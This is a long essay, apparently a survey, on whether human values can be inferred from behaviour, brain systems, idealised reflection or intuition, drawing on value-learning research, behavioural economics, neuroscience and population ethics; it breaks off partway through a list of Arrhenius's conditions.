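Inferring preferences from choices depends heavily on assumptions about how people choose. Suppose Nadia picks tea over coffee ten times in a row, and her host starts with no idea which she likes better. He is 95% sure that she has an 80% chance of picking the drink she prefers each time. He leaves a 5% chance that she works in reverse and has only a 20% chance of picking it. A normal tea-lover and a reversed coffee-lover would each pick tea ten times running with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so her choices fit both equally well.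 For a normal coffee-lover or a reversed tea-lover, the probability is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. So the host should be about 95% confident that Nadia prefers tea.

Watching Nadia choose tea another thousand times wouldn't raise that figure, because it comes from his initial opinion about how she chooses. If he had started out 50% sure that she chose the opposite of what she preferred, he would never learn anything about her preference.

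Hardly anyone would take the reversed Nadia seriously, but evolution doesn't justify ignoring her, because natural selection acts on what animals do. An animal that hated food and always did what it hated most would eat as well as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss the idea that apparent biases were efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They object that this assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which is false, since many people use contraception.

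The theorem therefore doesn't undermine the ordinary belief that Nadia likes tea, which rests on an assumption nobody has much reason to doubt. It is a bigger problem when people's assumptions are vague or conflict. Almost everyone would agree that a social security number shouldn't affect what someone pays for a keyboard, but we can't work out from this how much the keyboard is worth to them. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The students in Slovic and Tversky's experiment disagreed about which answers to Allais's questions were mistakes.

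Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because what they say is part of their behaviour. One reader of *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay about machines that would learn what humans care about, suggested starting from what people say about how they want their lives to go. The author replied that this assumes people can be mistaken about anything except that. The reader admitted to being "almost certainly" mistaken about that too.

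### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what people do, but the same action can have different motives. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with a very strong hand. Bob could beat it only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls, and either of two goals, which are exact opposites in this hand, could explain why. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confident manner.

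If Alice were a computer program, we might learn what she wants by reading her code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Watching her play other hands, such as one in which she knows Bob's cards, would also help, provided she wants the same thing in those hands and pursues it sensibly.

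Reading an agent's code reveals its values only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Brains have no labels, so a neuroscientist would need to assume what a pattern of activity represents. A reader of Armstrong's essay proposed that an agent has a reward function if it predicts the results of its actions and picks the action whose predicted result maximises some quantity, as many chess programs do. If human brains worked like this, researchers could try to measure the quantity. But Berridge's work suggests that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. A scientist who could measure both would still have to decide which, if either, counts as valuing something.

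### Watching people learn

Another reader proposed replacing the assumption that people are rational with the weaker assumption that they learn. In the reader's example, a hungry toddler has a cupcake and a cricket in front of him. The first time, he puts the cricket in his mouth and cries. We can't infer much from this, since he may not know what either tastes like. But if by the fiftieth time he reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, we can infer that he prefers it. His crying and smiling also become evidence of what he likes, because he makes the choice followed by crying less often and the one followed by smiling more often.

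This is similar to Plott's view that people discover their preferences through practice, and it's a plausible way to learn whether a child likes cupcakes. But it also assumes that repetition moves people towards what they value. Addiction is an obvious exception, because a smoker may reach for cigarettes more reliably every year while increasingly wishing he didn't. People also rarely get fifty attempts at the choices that matter most to them, such as a career or a marriage.

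### Assuming particular mistakes

Programmers who want a computer to infer values have to write their assumptions down. The most common one is that people choose at random but favour better options. In the standard version, if Nadia chooses tea with probability P, then

P / (1 − P) = exp(β × (reward of tea − reward of coffee)),

where a higher β means fewer random slips. If she chooses tea 80% of the time, the left side is 4, so β times the difference in reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. With a β of 1, the difference is 1.39. With a β of 0.5, it is 2.77.

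*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an assumption of this kind. An observer who misjudges how randomly someone acts only gets the scale of the rewards wrong. But the method doesn't cover people whose choices never vary, because it uses variation in choices to infer how strongly someone prefers one option to another. If someone is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, the observer can still recover the reward function that best explains their behaviour, but that function includes the mistake.

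Many human errors don't occur at random. Hugo makes the mistake of smoking every time he is with friends, and random slips wouldn't follow that pattern. A program that assumed all his errors were random would conclude that he likes smoking with friends.

In a 2016 paper, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman therefore gave their program specific biases to look for. The program compared several explanations at once, including false beliefs and the kind of discounting that made Omar want 80 dollars in advance but take 50 on the day. In their examples, a person walks through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. Someone who sets out for the café but stops at the doughnut shop on the way may have given in to temptation. Someone who takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop probably prefers the café and expects to be tempted. A program that could explain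 errors only as random slips would have no good explanation for the detour.

Evans and his co-authors also asked people to infer preferences from the same kinds of behaviour. Like the program, the participants allowed for systematic errors when explaining some choices. This is evidence that people share some of the necessary assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. For example, if the person takes the longer route because he likes the river, and the program doesn't consider scenery, it will wrongly infer that he fears temptation.

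More recent methods replace a list of biases with other information. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the user sets an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the program finds every reward function that respects the limit. If Hugo spends half his evenings alone, his behaviour falls short by an average of 1 point an evening under the anti-rational explanation, 0.5 under the explanation that he wants to quit, and 0 under the other two. A limit of 0.6 therefore excludes only the anti-rational explanation, while a limit of 0.4 also excludes the explanation that he wants to quit. The user's choice of limit thus partly determines what the program can conclude about what Hugo wants.

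*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a way to infer rewards from behaviour without specifying people's mistakes in advance. A program is trained on many examples of behaviour paired with the reward functions behind them, and then infers the rewards behind new behaviour. This can work even when the behaviour is far from optimal, but someone has to supply the correct rewards for the examples. An experimenter can do that by telling people to fetch a cup and recording how they do it. For life choices, people's own reports may be the best available substitute. Such reports were fairly accurate in Morris and colleagues' study of imaginary homes, but the study tested them on only nine attributes, all chosen by the experimenters.

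### Hidden values and missing values

An observer may be unable to identify a person's values even though the person has them. If two suitcases weigh 30 kilos together, we can't work out each one's weight from the total, though each has a definite weight. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has a reward function and a planner, and prove that an observer can't recover them from the policy alone.

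The theorem doesn't establish the stronger claim that begins Armstrong's essay, that humans have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. We would also have to accept that nothing apart from behaviour could make one explanation true and the others false, and the poker game is a reason to doubt that. If Alice hopes to seduce Bob, she is not trying to win his money, even if nobody watching could tell.

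The machine with buttons is different, because we know its entire program and still have no reason to prefer one interpretation. It probably has no hidden goal. When a person's behaviour is ambiguous, we often can't tell whether they have a hidden goal, like Alice, or none, like the machine.

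## Is there a true set of values beneath the inconsistent ones?

A person whose choices conflict may still have one consistent set of underlying values. Many economists think people do have such a set, and that their choices conflict because they make mistakes. Others look for it in one part of the brain, or in what someone would want if she knew more and reasoned better. Some deny that a consistent set exists.

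These views differ about whether a person's true values are unknown or indeterminate. If they are unknown, more thought or better evidence could help her learn what they are. That wouldn't help if they are indeterminate, because then nothing about her determines what they are.

### Preferences beneath a layer of mistakes

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug. Some students received a mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Others said at which prices they would take money instead of a mug. Both groups were choosing between a mug and money, but the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the others. The usual explanation is that the sellers were thinking about losing a mug, and losses matter more to people than gains.

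Many behavioural economists treat effects like this as mistakes that hide a person's real preferences. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The economist's job is then to work out what the person would have chosen under those conditions. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this method preference purification.

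Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the method pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the shell, for example by the effect of losses on attention, but the economists who use this picture assume that the agent inside is rational without offering a psychology for it. In the mug experiment, removing the effect of thinking about a loss doesn't obviously show that the mug's true value is $3.12, because the students who gave that figure were thinking about a gain, which is also a way of framing the question.

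Infante and colleagues make the same point with a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Being hungry when they chose was a poor reason to want a Mars bar a week later. But we can't infer from this whether a given worker really prefers a Mars bar or an apple. She could know everything about both snacks, have perfect self-control, and still need to decide how much pleasure matters to her compared with health.

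Some choices are plainly mistakes, as Infante and colleagues accept. Energy companies sell identical electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so an economist can find the mistake by comparing the bills. But the economist has no comparable way to rank apples against Mars bars for a particular person.

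Sunstein and Thaler come close to conceding this themselves. They describe a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food the director displays most prominently, and write that the customers' "true 'preferences' do not formally exist" if the arrangement has a large effect. Yet they say their policies aim to make people better off by those people's own judgement. If the customers have no settled judgement about cake and fruit, the director must rely at least partly on her own view of what is good for them.

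Defenders of purification reply by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together (*The Econ within or the Econ above*). On the structural account, purifying someone's preferences doesn't require an inner agent who would have got everything right. Infante and colleagues also acknowledge, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

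This reply removes the implausible psychology but doesn't solve the problem of the mug. A student who would sell at $7.12 and buy at $3.12 could become consistent by lowering the first price, raising the second, or settling on $5. Purification can therefore recover unknown preferences when something besides consistency determines the right answer, as the electricity bills do. Otherwise, the person's preferences may be indeterminate, and the economist who purifies them has to choose for her.

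### A ranking built only from choices

Economists can avoid this problem by not looking for anything beneath the choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a working paper that they published in a journal in 2009, proposed a way to rank options for a person whose choices sometimes conflict. Roughly, option x ranks above option y if she never chooses y when x is available. In symbols,

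x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every X that contains both x and y, and for every d.

Here X is the set of available options, d is an "ancillary condition" (Bernheim and Rangel's term), and C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that an adviser wouldn't count as part of the options, such as the time of day or an arbitrary number she has just seen.

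Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating conditions from options by imagining that someone else makes the decision. Suppose a friend chooses a car for a buyer. A red car is still red when the friend picks it, so its colour is part of the option. But "a car that she picks herself on Monday" no longer describes the car, because the description includes a condition of the choice. If economists counted every such detail as part of the option, each option would occur in only one decision, and her past choices could never guide a later one.

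Suppose a student would pay at most $3.12 for a mug but, if she owned it, would sell it only for $7.12 or more. Under the rule, the mug ranks above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12. The sums in between have no ranking against the mug, because she would choose the mug if she owned it and the money if she didn't.

The rule can never produce a circular ranking. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, and someone offered her all three. She couldn't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that she chooses something from any finite set of options, so this ranking is impossible. Someone whose choices between pairs go in a circle still has to pick one option when offered all of them, and that choice leaves at least one pair unranked.

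Unlike expected utility theory, the rule doesn't require independence. If a man always chooses A over B and D over C in Allais's questions, the rule ranks A above B and D above C, though expected utility theory can't. If he changes one of these answers when an experimenter spells out the gambles in steps, the rule leaves that pair unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel describe the rule as the most discerning one that never overrules a choice, but it often leaves the hardest questions open. A month ahead, Omar preferred 80 dollars to an earlier payment of 50, but when the day of the earlier payment came, he took the 50. Some people would trust his first choice because temptation hadn't yet affected him. Others would trust his second because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel argue that his choices can't settle this dispute. An adviser can get a ranking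 by discarding one of the choices, but needs some other reason to decide which one to discard.

Because the rule uses the word "never", random slips can also stop it from ranking two options. The first student in Tversky's experiment chose gamble a over gamble e in only three of 20 trials. If those three choices count, the rule doesn't rank e above a. An adviser could discard them as lapses of attention, but this brings back the problem of telling mistakes from preferences.

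Bernheim and Rangel define a person's welfare by her choices, not by any objective behind them, so she may have a definite preference between two options that their rule leaves unranked. Her conflicting choices may simply hide it. Without knowing whether she has such a preference, an adviser can use the rule to tell her to refuse $1 for the mug and accept $20, but not whether to accept $5.

### Values in one part of the brain

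Conflicting choices might come from separate systems in the brain, of which only one holds the person's real values. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe two ways in which animals learn what to do. A model-based system has an internal map of how the world works and uses it to predict what each action would lead to. This requires a great deal of calculation, because each action can lead to many possible futures. A model-free system avoids the calculation by storing a value for each action and adjusting it after each experience. In the simplest case, where the reward comes at once,

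new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where α sets how fast the animal learns.

Imagine a rat that gets cheese by pressing a lever and has stored a value of 10 for pressing it. It then learns, away from the lever, that the cheese has gone bad and is now worth −10. A model-based system predicts the bad cheese and stops the rat from pressing. A model-free system doesn't represent the cheese, so the stored value stays at 10 until the rat presses the lever and eats. With a learning rate (α) of 0.2, the value falls to 6 after the first meal, 2.8 after the second, about 0.2 after the third and −1.8 after the fourth.

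In Pavlovian learning, a cue triggers a response directly, whether or not the response helps. Wayne Hershberger showed this in 1986 by putting chicks near a food dish that moved away when they walked towards it and came closer when they walked away. The chicks kept chasing the dish.

In 2012 the writer Luke Muehlhauser suggested that humans might have a hidden utility function in the model-based system, one that would be visible in their choices if the other two systems didn't also influence them. He thought that on reflection he might accept an extrapolation of that system's preferences as his own values, and reject the others as rough approximations. If so, people would have definite values that neuroscientists might eventually discover. Muehlhauser cautioned that nobody knew how the systems interact, or whether the model-based one uses anything like a coherent utility function.

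Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI safety, had told him that the idea sounded suspiciously convenient, because love and friendship might turn out to belong to the other two systems. A father who comforts his crying child may be responding directly to the cry, without predicting the results of his options. It would be strange to conclude that he cares less about the child than about the pension he planned carefully.

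The systems are also less clearly divided than they would have to be for Muehlhauser's suggestion to work. Dayan and Berridge analyse an experiment in which M. J. F. Robinson and Berridge slid a lever into a rat's chamber whenever they squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that imitate a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it straight away, before tasting any salt in their new state.

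A value stored from earlier experience would have kept the rats away from the lever. Dayan and Berridge therefore argue that Pavlovian reactions can use a model too, by combining what a cue predicts with what the body currently needs. If they are right, separating the model-based parts of the mind from the rest doesn't separate planning from instinct.

A planner also needs a source for its values. A man may predict that one road leads to a quiet evening and another to a party, but he still needs some way to evaluate both. Dayan and Berridge explain that an animal may get such values from memories of how good an outcome was the last time. So the planning system may depend on the same likes and dislikes that Muehlhauser hoped to set aside. Planning doesn't guarantee consistency either. Allais's questions involve no habits or tempting cues, yet many people who think about them carefully still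 violate independence.

### Values in the way people divide up their options

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that even a complete record of what a person's brain treats as rewarding would leave out some of their values. Her main example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household and now rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. She could just as easily ask whether to have something spicy, and which question she asks affects what she eats.

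Aronowitz uses the term "state space" for the options and outcomes that someone distinguishes when making a decision. The world contains too many possibilities for anyone to consider one by one, so people group them. If people always grouped possibilities in whatever way best served their current goals, the grouping would only reflect those goals. An engineer could build robots that work this way, giving one that solves a hedge maze a simple floor plan and one that trims the maze the height of every hedge. Anyone who knew each robot's purpose could work out how it should divide up the maze.

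People also group possibilities in ways inherited from their past and their culture. In a 2018 study, Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim had French and German speakers watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tended to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which is also where they tend to use a new verb. German speakers didn't, and they often use one verb for the whole movement. Aronowitz concludes that the way people group possibilities contains information about what matters to them that their current rewards don't, and that this information is part of their values.

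Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent. Masha could resolve the conflict by dropping the old question or by deciding that the distinction still means something to her. If only explicit values counted, she would have to drop the question. Aronowitz also describes Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects them. She thinks the habit gives him some reason to start caring.

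Aronowitz makes a good case that Masha's habits carry traces of her earlier values, but she may no longer hold those values. If a man reaches for a light switch on the wrong side of the door because that's where it was in his old home, we wouldn't conclude that part of him wants to move back. Aronowitz also says she found no research on whether people's past values survive in how they currently divide up their options. If Masha noticed her habit and felt that giving it up would be a loss, that would be better evidence than the habit itself that she still values part of her old life.

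If Aronowitz is right, someone who knew everything about Masha's brain might still find two conflicting sets of values in it, and neither would have to be the real one. How much the separation of meat and dairy matters to Masha would be indeterminate until she resolved the conflict.

### What a better-informed self would want

Many philosophers have looked for a person's true values in her idealised values, which are the values she would have after some improvement. In 1986, Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him feel worse while clear fluids would help. A version of Lonnie who knew all about his body and situation, and who reasoned without error, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton proposed that a person's good consists in what such an improved version of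 him would want his actual self to want.

David Lewis gave a related account in 1989, arguing that to value something is to want to want it. An addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug therefore doesn't value the drug. On Lewis's view, something is a value if people would want to want it once they had imagined it as fully and vividly as possible. He accepted that different people might end up valuing different things.

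Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version in 2004, as a goal for a future machine much more intelligent than people. He called it coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The machine would act on people's extrapolated wishes only where they agreed.

The best argument for these accounts is that they explain how people can be mistaken about what they value. Wentworth and Lorell proposed that feelings are evidence about values, but left open what that evidence was about. It could be about what an idealised self would value. In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives examples of the mistakes such a self might correct. One man wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Another is about to buy a grand piano, but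 would rather give the money to prevent deaths from malaria if he pictured those deaths vividly. A woman works passionately for a cause, but would reject her enthusiasm if she realised it came from a wish to impress a friend.

The robot puppy example doesn't really need an idealised self to explain it. The man cares about the happiness of things that can be happy, and he wrongly believes the puppy is one of them. As Carlsmith points out, the other examples involve more than a factual mistake. The man with the piano already knows how many lives he could save, so imagining them vividly would change the weight he gives them. The woman would abandon a goal because of where it came from. An account of idealised values has to explain why these changes would be corrections.

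### Can one person know every life?

David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have all the knowledge these accounts require. To compare the lives open to her, an ideal self would need to know what living each one is like. But some experiences depend on not having had others. A woman who remembers life in a dozen cities can't also know what it's like to have known only one village. An ideal self could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But her verdict might then depend on how her mind coped with remembering so many lives at once, which nobody can predict with confidence.

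Sobel also worried that an ideal self might be too superior to give useful advice. The ideal self might see an ordinary human life the way most of us would see life after severe brain damage, and decide that the actual self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati developed a similar objection in 1995. People's characters affect what they can appreciate, so a shy person and a bold one can learn the same facts about a life on the stage and appreciate very different things about it. A person would need incompatible traits to fully appreciate both points of view. And if she changed enough to have them, her actual self could reasonably ask why the changed self's preferences should have any authority over her.

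In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise desires when explaining what is valuable. People trust a good clock over a bad one because it is more likely to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on any clock. Someone who thought that values existed independently of what people want could prefer informed desires for the same reason. But Railton and Lewis hold that what is valuable depends on what people would want under the right conditions, so they need a different reason to trust informed desires over the ones people already have.

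Sobel, who defends a view of this kind despite his earlier objections, replied in 2009 that when someone wants a thing, she wants it as it really is, and information helps her find out whether she does. This reply works well for Lonnie, who wanted milk because he was wrong about what it would do to him, but it gives less support to other improvements that philosophers often include, such as calmness or greater empathy. A woman who is furious about an injustice may see what happened as clearly as she will once she has calmed down, and care about it more.

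### Choosing how to improve

Carlsmith had been inclined to accept idealised values, but his main objection to them is that there are many ways to idealise someone. He suggests that a person would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy to have all the information these accounts call for. He imagines that such a version of himself wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light around, for reasons it can't explain in terms his present self could understand. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. The giant mind tells him that this would be a terrible mistake, and he can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or turned into an alien.

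Hardly anyone would decide whether to put down a sick dog by asking what the dog would want if it had a godlike intellect. A mind like that would have little in common with the dog. Defenders of idealisation need to explain why an idealised human mind wouldn't be just as different from the actual person's, or limit themselves to smaller improvements in how people think.

Less extreme improvements can also lead in different directions. Suppose a woman is going to read two books. One tends to make its readers selfish, the other generous, and whichever she reads first will make her dismiss the second. Either order gives her the same information, but her final values depend on which book she reads first. We also can't always say which influences are legitimate. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a novel containing no false statements or bad logic would turn him into an egoist. He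 might call the change brainwashing before he reads the novel and insight afterwards.

Philosophers sometimes answer that the right procedure for reflecting on one's values is the one the person accepts. But people are inconsistent about how to reflect as well as about what they want. A man may trust careful argument on some days and his gut on others. Even if he has a settled view about how to reflect, that view is another of his attitudes, and it isn't obvious why it should overrule the rest. He might endorse a method, discover that it would lead him to abandon his brother, and reasonably reject the method.

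To choose a procedure for idealising someone's values, we could ask which one he would choose if he were already idealised. That is circular, because we would need a procedure to find out what he would choose. Requiring him to approve of the procedure afterwards isn't enough either, since a cult that converted him would pass this test as easily as a good education. Carlsmith argues more generally that we can't use facts alone to choose the best way to idealise someone, without relying on values. This is true even of reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone's principles and judgements about cases agree, because people must decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition.

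Still, the idealised versions of a person may agree on a great deal. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would torture cats or devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that both would be mistakes for him. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, except that their rule looks for agreement among choices made under different conditions, not among idealised selves. A person's idealised values are definite where all the plausible versions of her agree, even if she doesn't yet know what those values are, and indeterminate where the versions disagree and nothing about her makes one of them the right one.

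How much a person's idealised selves would agree is an empirical question that nobody can currently answer. Carlsmith doesn't think agreement would settle the matter, because a person whose idealised selves were all cruel could still refuse to follow them.

### Values as useful descriptions

In 2019, the researcher Alexey Turchin argued that human values are useful descriptions of people rather than things inside them. He compared values to the summits of a mountain. One map may show a single summit where a more detailed map shows three, and both can be accurate. Similarly, "she values her independence" might summarise much of what a woman does without referring to anything that causes all of it.

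Turchin points out that circumstances strongly affect behaviour. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theological seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with plenty of time, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. According to a book by Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett that Turchin cites, measures of someone's character correlate at 0.3 or less with what they do in a new situation.

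This evidence is weaker than it looks. A student who hurries past may value both helping people and keeping his promise to the waiting audience, or he may not have looked at the man properly. A single action is hard to predict, but Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that people's behaviour is much more consistent when averaged over many days. Turchin also relies on the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards became abusive, but later archival research found that the experimenters had coached them. Circumstances clearly matter a great deal, but they could affect which of her values a person acts on, and that wouldn't mean she has none.

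Turchin's second argument is that the same behaviour can come from a balance of opposing wishes. If a man badly wants a slice of cake and just as badly wants to stick to his diet, he leaves the cake alone, and an observer might conclude that he has no interest in it. The balance may change when he is tired or among friends. This is a good reason not to treat each habit as a value. But the argument explains the man's behaviour by two conflicting desires, so it better supports the view that his values are inconsistent than the view that they are only descriptions.

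Turchin also suggests that values would exist only if researchers could find a part of the brain that contained them as explicit rules. That sets the standard too high. Whether someone knows French is a matter of fact, even if no part of their brain contains a list of its rules. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that beliefs and desires are real patterns in people's behaviour, much as a centre of gravity is real although nobody could find it by cutting an object open. Turchin agrees that descriptions of people's values aren't arbitrary. For instance, if a woman visited her mother for thirty years, any sensible description of her values will include that she cared about her mother.

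The writer Phil Goetz raised a harder problem in 2010, when he argued that there is no principled line between a person's values and her biases. He tells a story, which may not be true, about students who looked interested whenever their professor moved to the left of the room and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of term, he was giving all his lectures from the front left corner without noticing. The professor may have acquired a bias towards the left, or he may have been satisfying a preference for attentive students. It would be even harder to say which if he stood in the same corner the following term, with new students.

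Goetz concluded that our judgements about which desires are true values follow no consistent rule. Most people think a couple who use contraception are getting what they want, although sexual desire evolved because it led to children. This suggests that values are what people enjoy, not what the enjoyment evolved to achieve. But by that rule, a craving for sugar is a true value and not a bias left over from a time when sugar was scarce, and so is any pleasure that men take in violence. Most people would rather treat at least the violence as something to overcome.

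People could answer that they endorse their use of contraception and wish they didn't enjoy violence. This is Lewis's test of what someone wants to want, and it sorts these cases the way most people expect. Goetz thought the same problem arises again for what people want to want. A warrior in Homer's poems wanted to be good at violence and hoped his son would be too, and reflection would have confirmed his values just as it confirms ours. Goetz thought human preferences form a network that can settle into many stable arrangements, and that the line between value and bias looks obvious only to someone whose preferences have already settled into one of them.

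He also thought that a value consists of a person's knowledge, ways of thinking and surroundings taken together, so there is no answer to what she would value in very different surroundings. That goes too far, because a customer who moves to another country and pays too much for electricity there is making the same mistake as before, and a mother who emigrates doesn't usually stop caring about her children. Goetz's examples show that no single rule separates values from biases in every case, but the line can still be clear in many cases. His examples are most convincing about questions that a person's life has never forced her to answer, such as how many strangers' lives she would weigh against her daughter's. Her answers may be indeterminate now and depend on what happens to her later.

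## How much can intuition and philosophical argument reveal?

Hardly anyone has to choose between saving her own daughter and saving several strangers, but anyone can imagine the choice and notice what seems right. Philosophers call these reactions intuitions. They use them to test general principles, and use principles to correct intuitions that don't fit. Someone who does this might learn about values her life has never tested, but she might also make up an answer and mistake it for one she already had.

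### Adjusting principles and judgements

Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s to explain how people justify rules of logic. They give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and a conclusion if it breaks a rule they won't change. In 1971 John Rawls applied it to ethics and called the resulting agreement between principles and judgements "reflective equilibrium".

Someone who uses reflective equilibrium starts by collecting her judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls wanted her to include only judgements she makes confidently, when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she changes whichever she is less willing to keep, and she goes on until no conflicts remain.

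Suppose Clara thinks it would be wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit. She also thinks it's permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and she sees no important moral difference between the two cases. Carlsmith points out in a later essay that all three claims seem right but can't all be true. Clara could stop buying expensive suits or decide that distance matters.

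To check whether distance matters, she could imagine a child drowning on the other side of the world whom she can save by pressing a button that ruins her suit. If she still thinks she has to save the child, distance doesn't explain why she judged her original cases differently. She then needs to find another difference, such as how many other people could help, or change her mind about the suit.

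Norman Daniels developed a wider version of the method, in which Clara also considers rival principles and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other areas of philosophy. He required these theories to have some independent support. If Clara believed a theory of human nature only because it justified buying suits, the theory would add nothing to her case for buying them.

### Changing one feature at a time

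The thought experiment of Clara's button changes where the child is, but not what Clara gives up by helping or the result. If her judgement changes, the difference in distance probably explains why.

Many of the best-known thought experiments involve a runaway vehicle that is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. One possible reason is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect.

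But Push also differs from Switch in that the bystander touches his victim. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) therefore included a third case, Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor. The victim's death is still the means of saving the five, but nobody touches him. About 1,400 people with graduate degrees each rated Switch and one of the other cases from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). The average ratings were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch.

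So physical contact seems to account for about half of the difference between Push and Switch. Someone who thinks that contact shouldn't matter much now has a reason to discount part of her reaction to Push. But it's hard to be sure that only one feature has changed. Schwitzgebel said in a reply to readers of *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that he had tried to match cases on everything else that might affect people, including how gruesome and how close the deaths are, and found it almost impossible.

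### Parfit's three populations

In 1984 Derek Parfit described a conflict that is much harder to resolve. The table shows a version of it that uses numbers to represent how well people's lives go. Any life with a score above zero is worth living.

| Population | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 100 and 1 million at 20 | 120 million | 60 |
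| B | 2 million at 70 | 140 million | 70 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because the original million are as well off as before and the extra people have lives worth living. B seems better than A+, because total and average wellbeing are both higher and everyone is equally well off. But many people also think B is worse than A, because everyone in B has a worse life than anyone in A and, in their view, the larger population doesn't make up for this.

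These three judgements conflict. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is not worse than A.

Clara could accept that B is better than A, since 70 is still a good life. But the same reasoning applies to B. We can add two million people at 10. Moving all four million people to 45 then raises both the total and the average. Ten such steps can lead from a million people at 100 to just over a billion at less than 1. The result is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

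Carlsmith points out that the argument also works for the length of a single life. Fifty years at a wellbeing level of 100 could be traded for a hundred years at 70, and so on, until the life is enormously long but only just pleasant, like a contented lizard's. Many people would refuse that trade for themselves, so the conflict can arise in a person's preferences about her own life as well as in her views about populations.

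### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Someone might hope that a cleverer ranking of populations would avoid the problem. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking can satisfy certain conditions that most people find very plausible. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, summarises several of his results. One of them uses four conditions, which in simplified form are:

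- Some population of equally happy people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living.
- Making everyone better off and also adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- For any group of well-off people, there is a number of badly-off people large enough that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to live equally well, at a level slightly above that of the badly off.
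- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, then the equal population is better.

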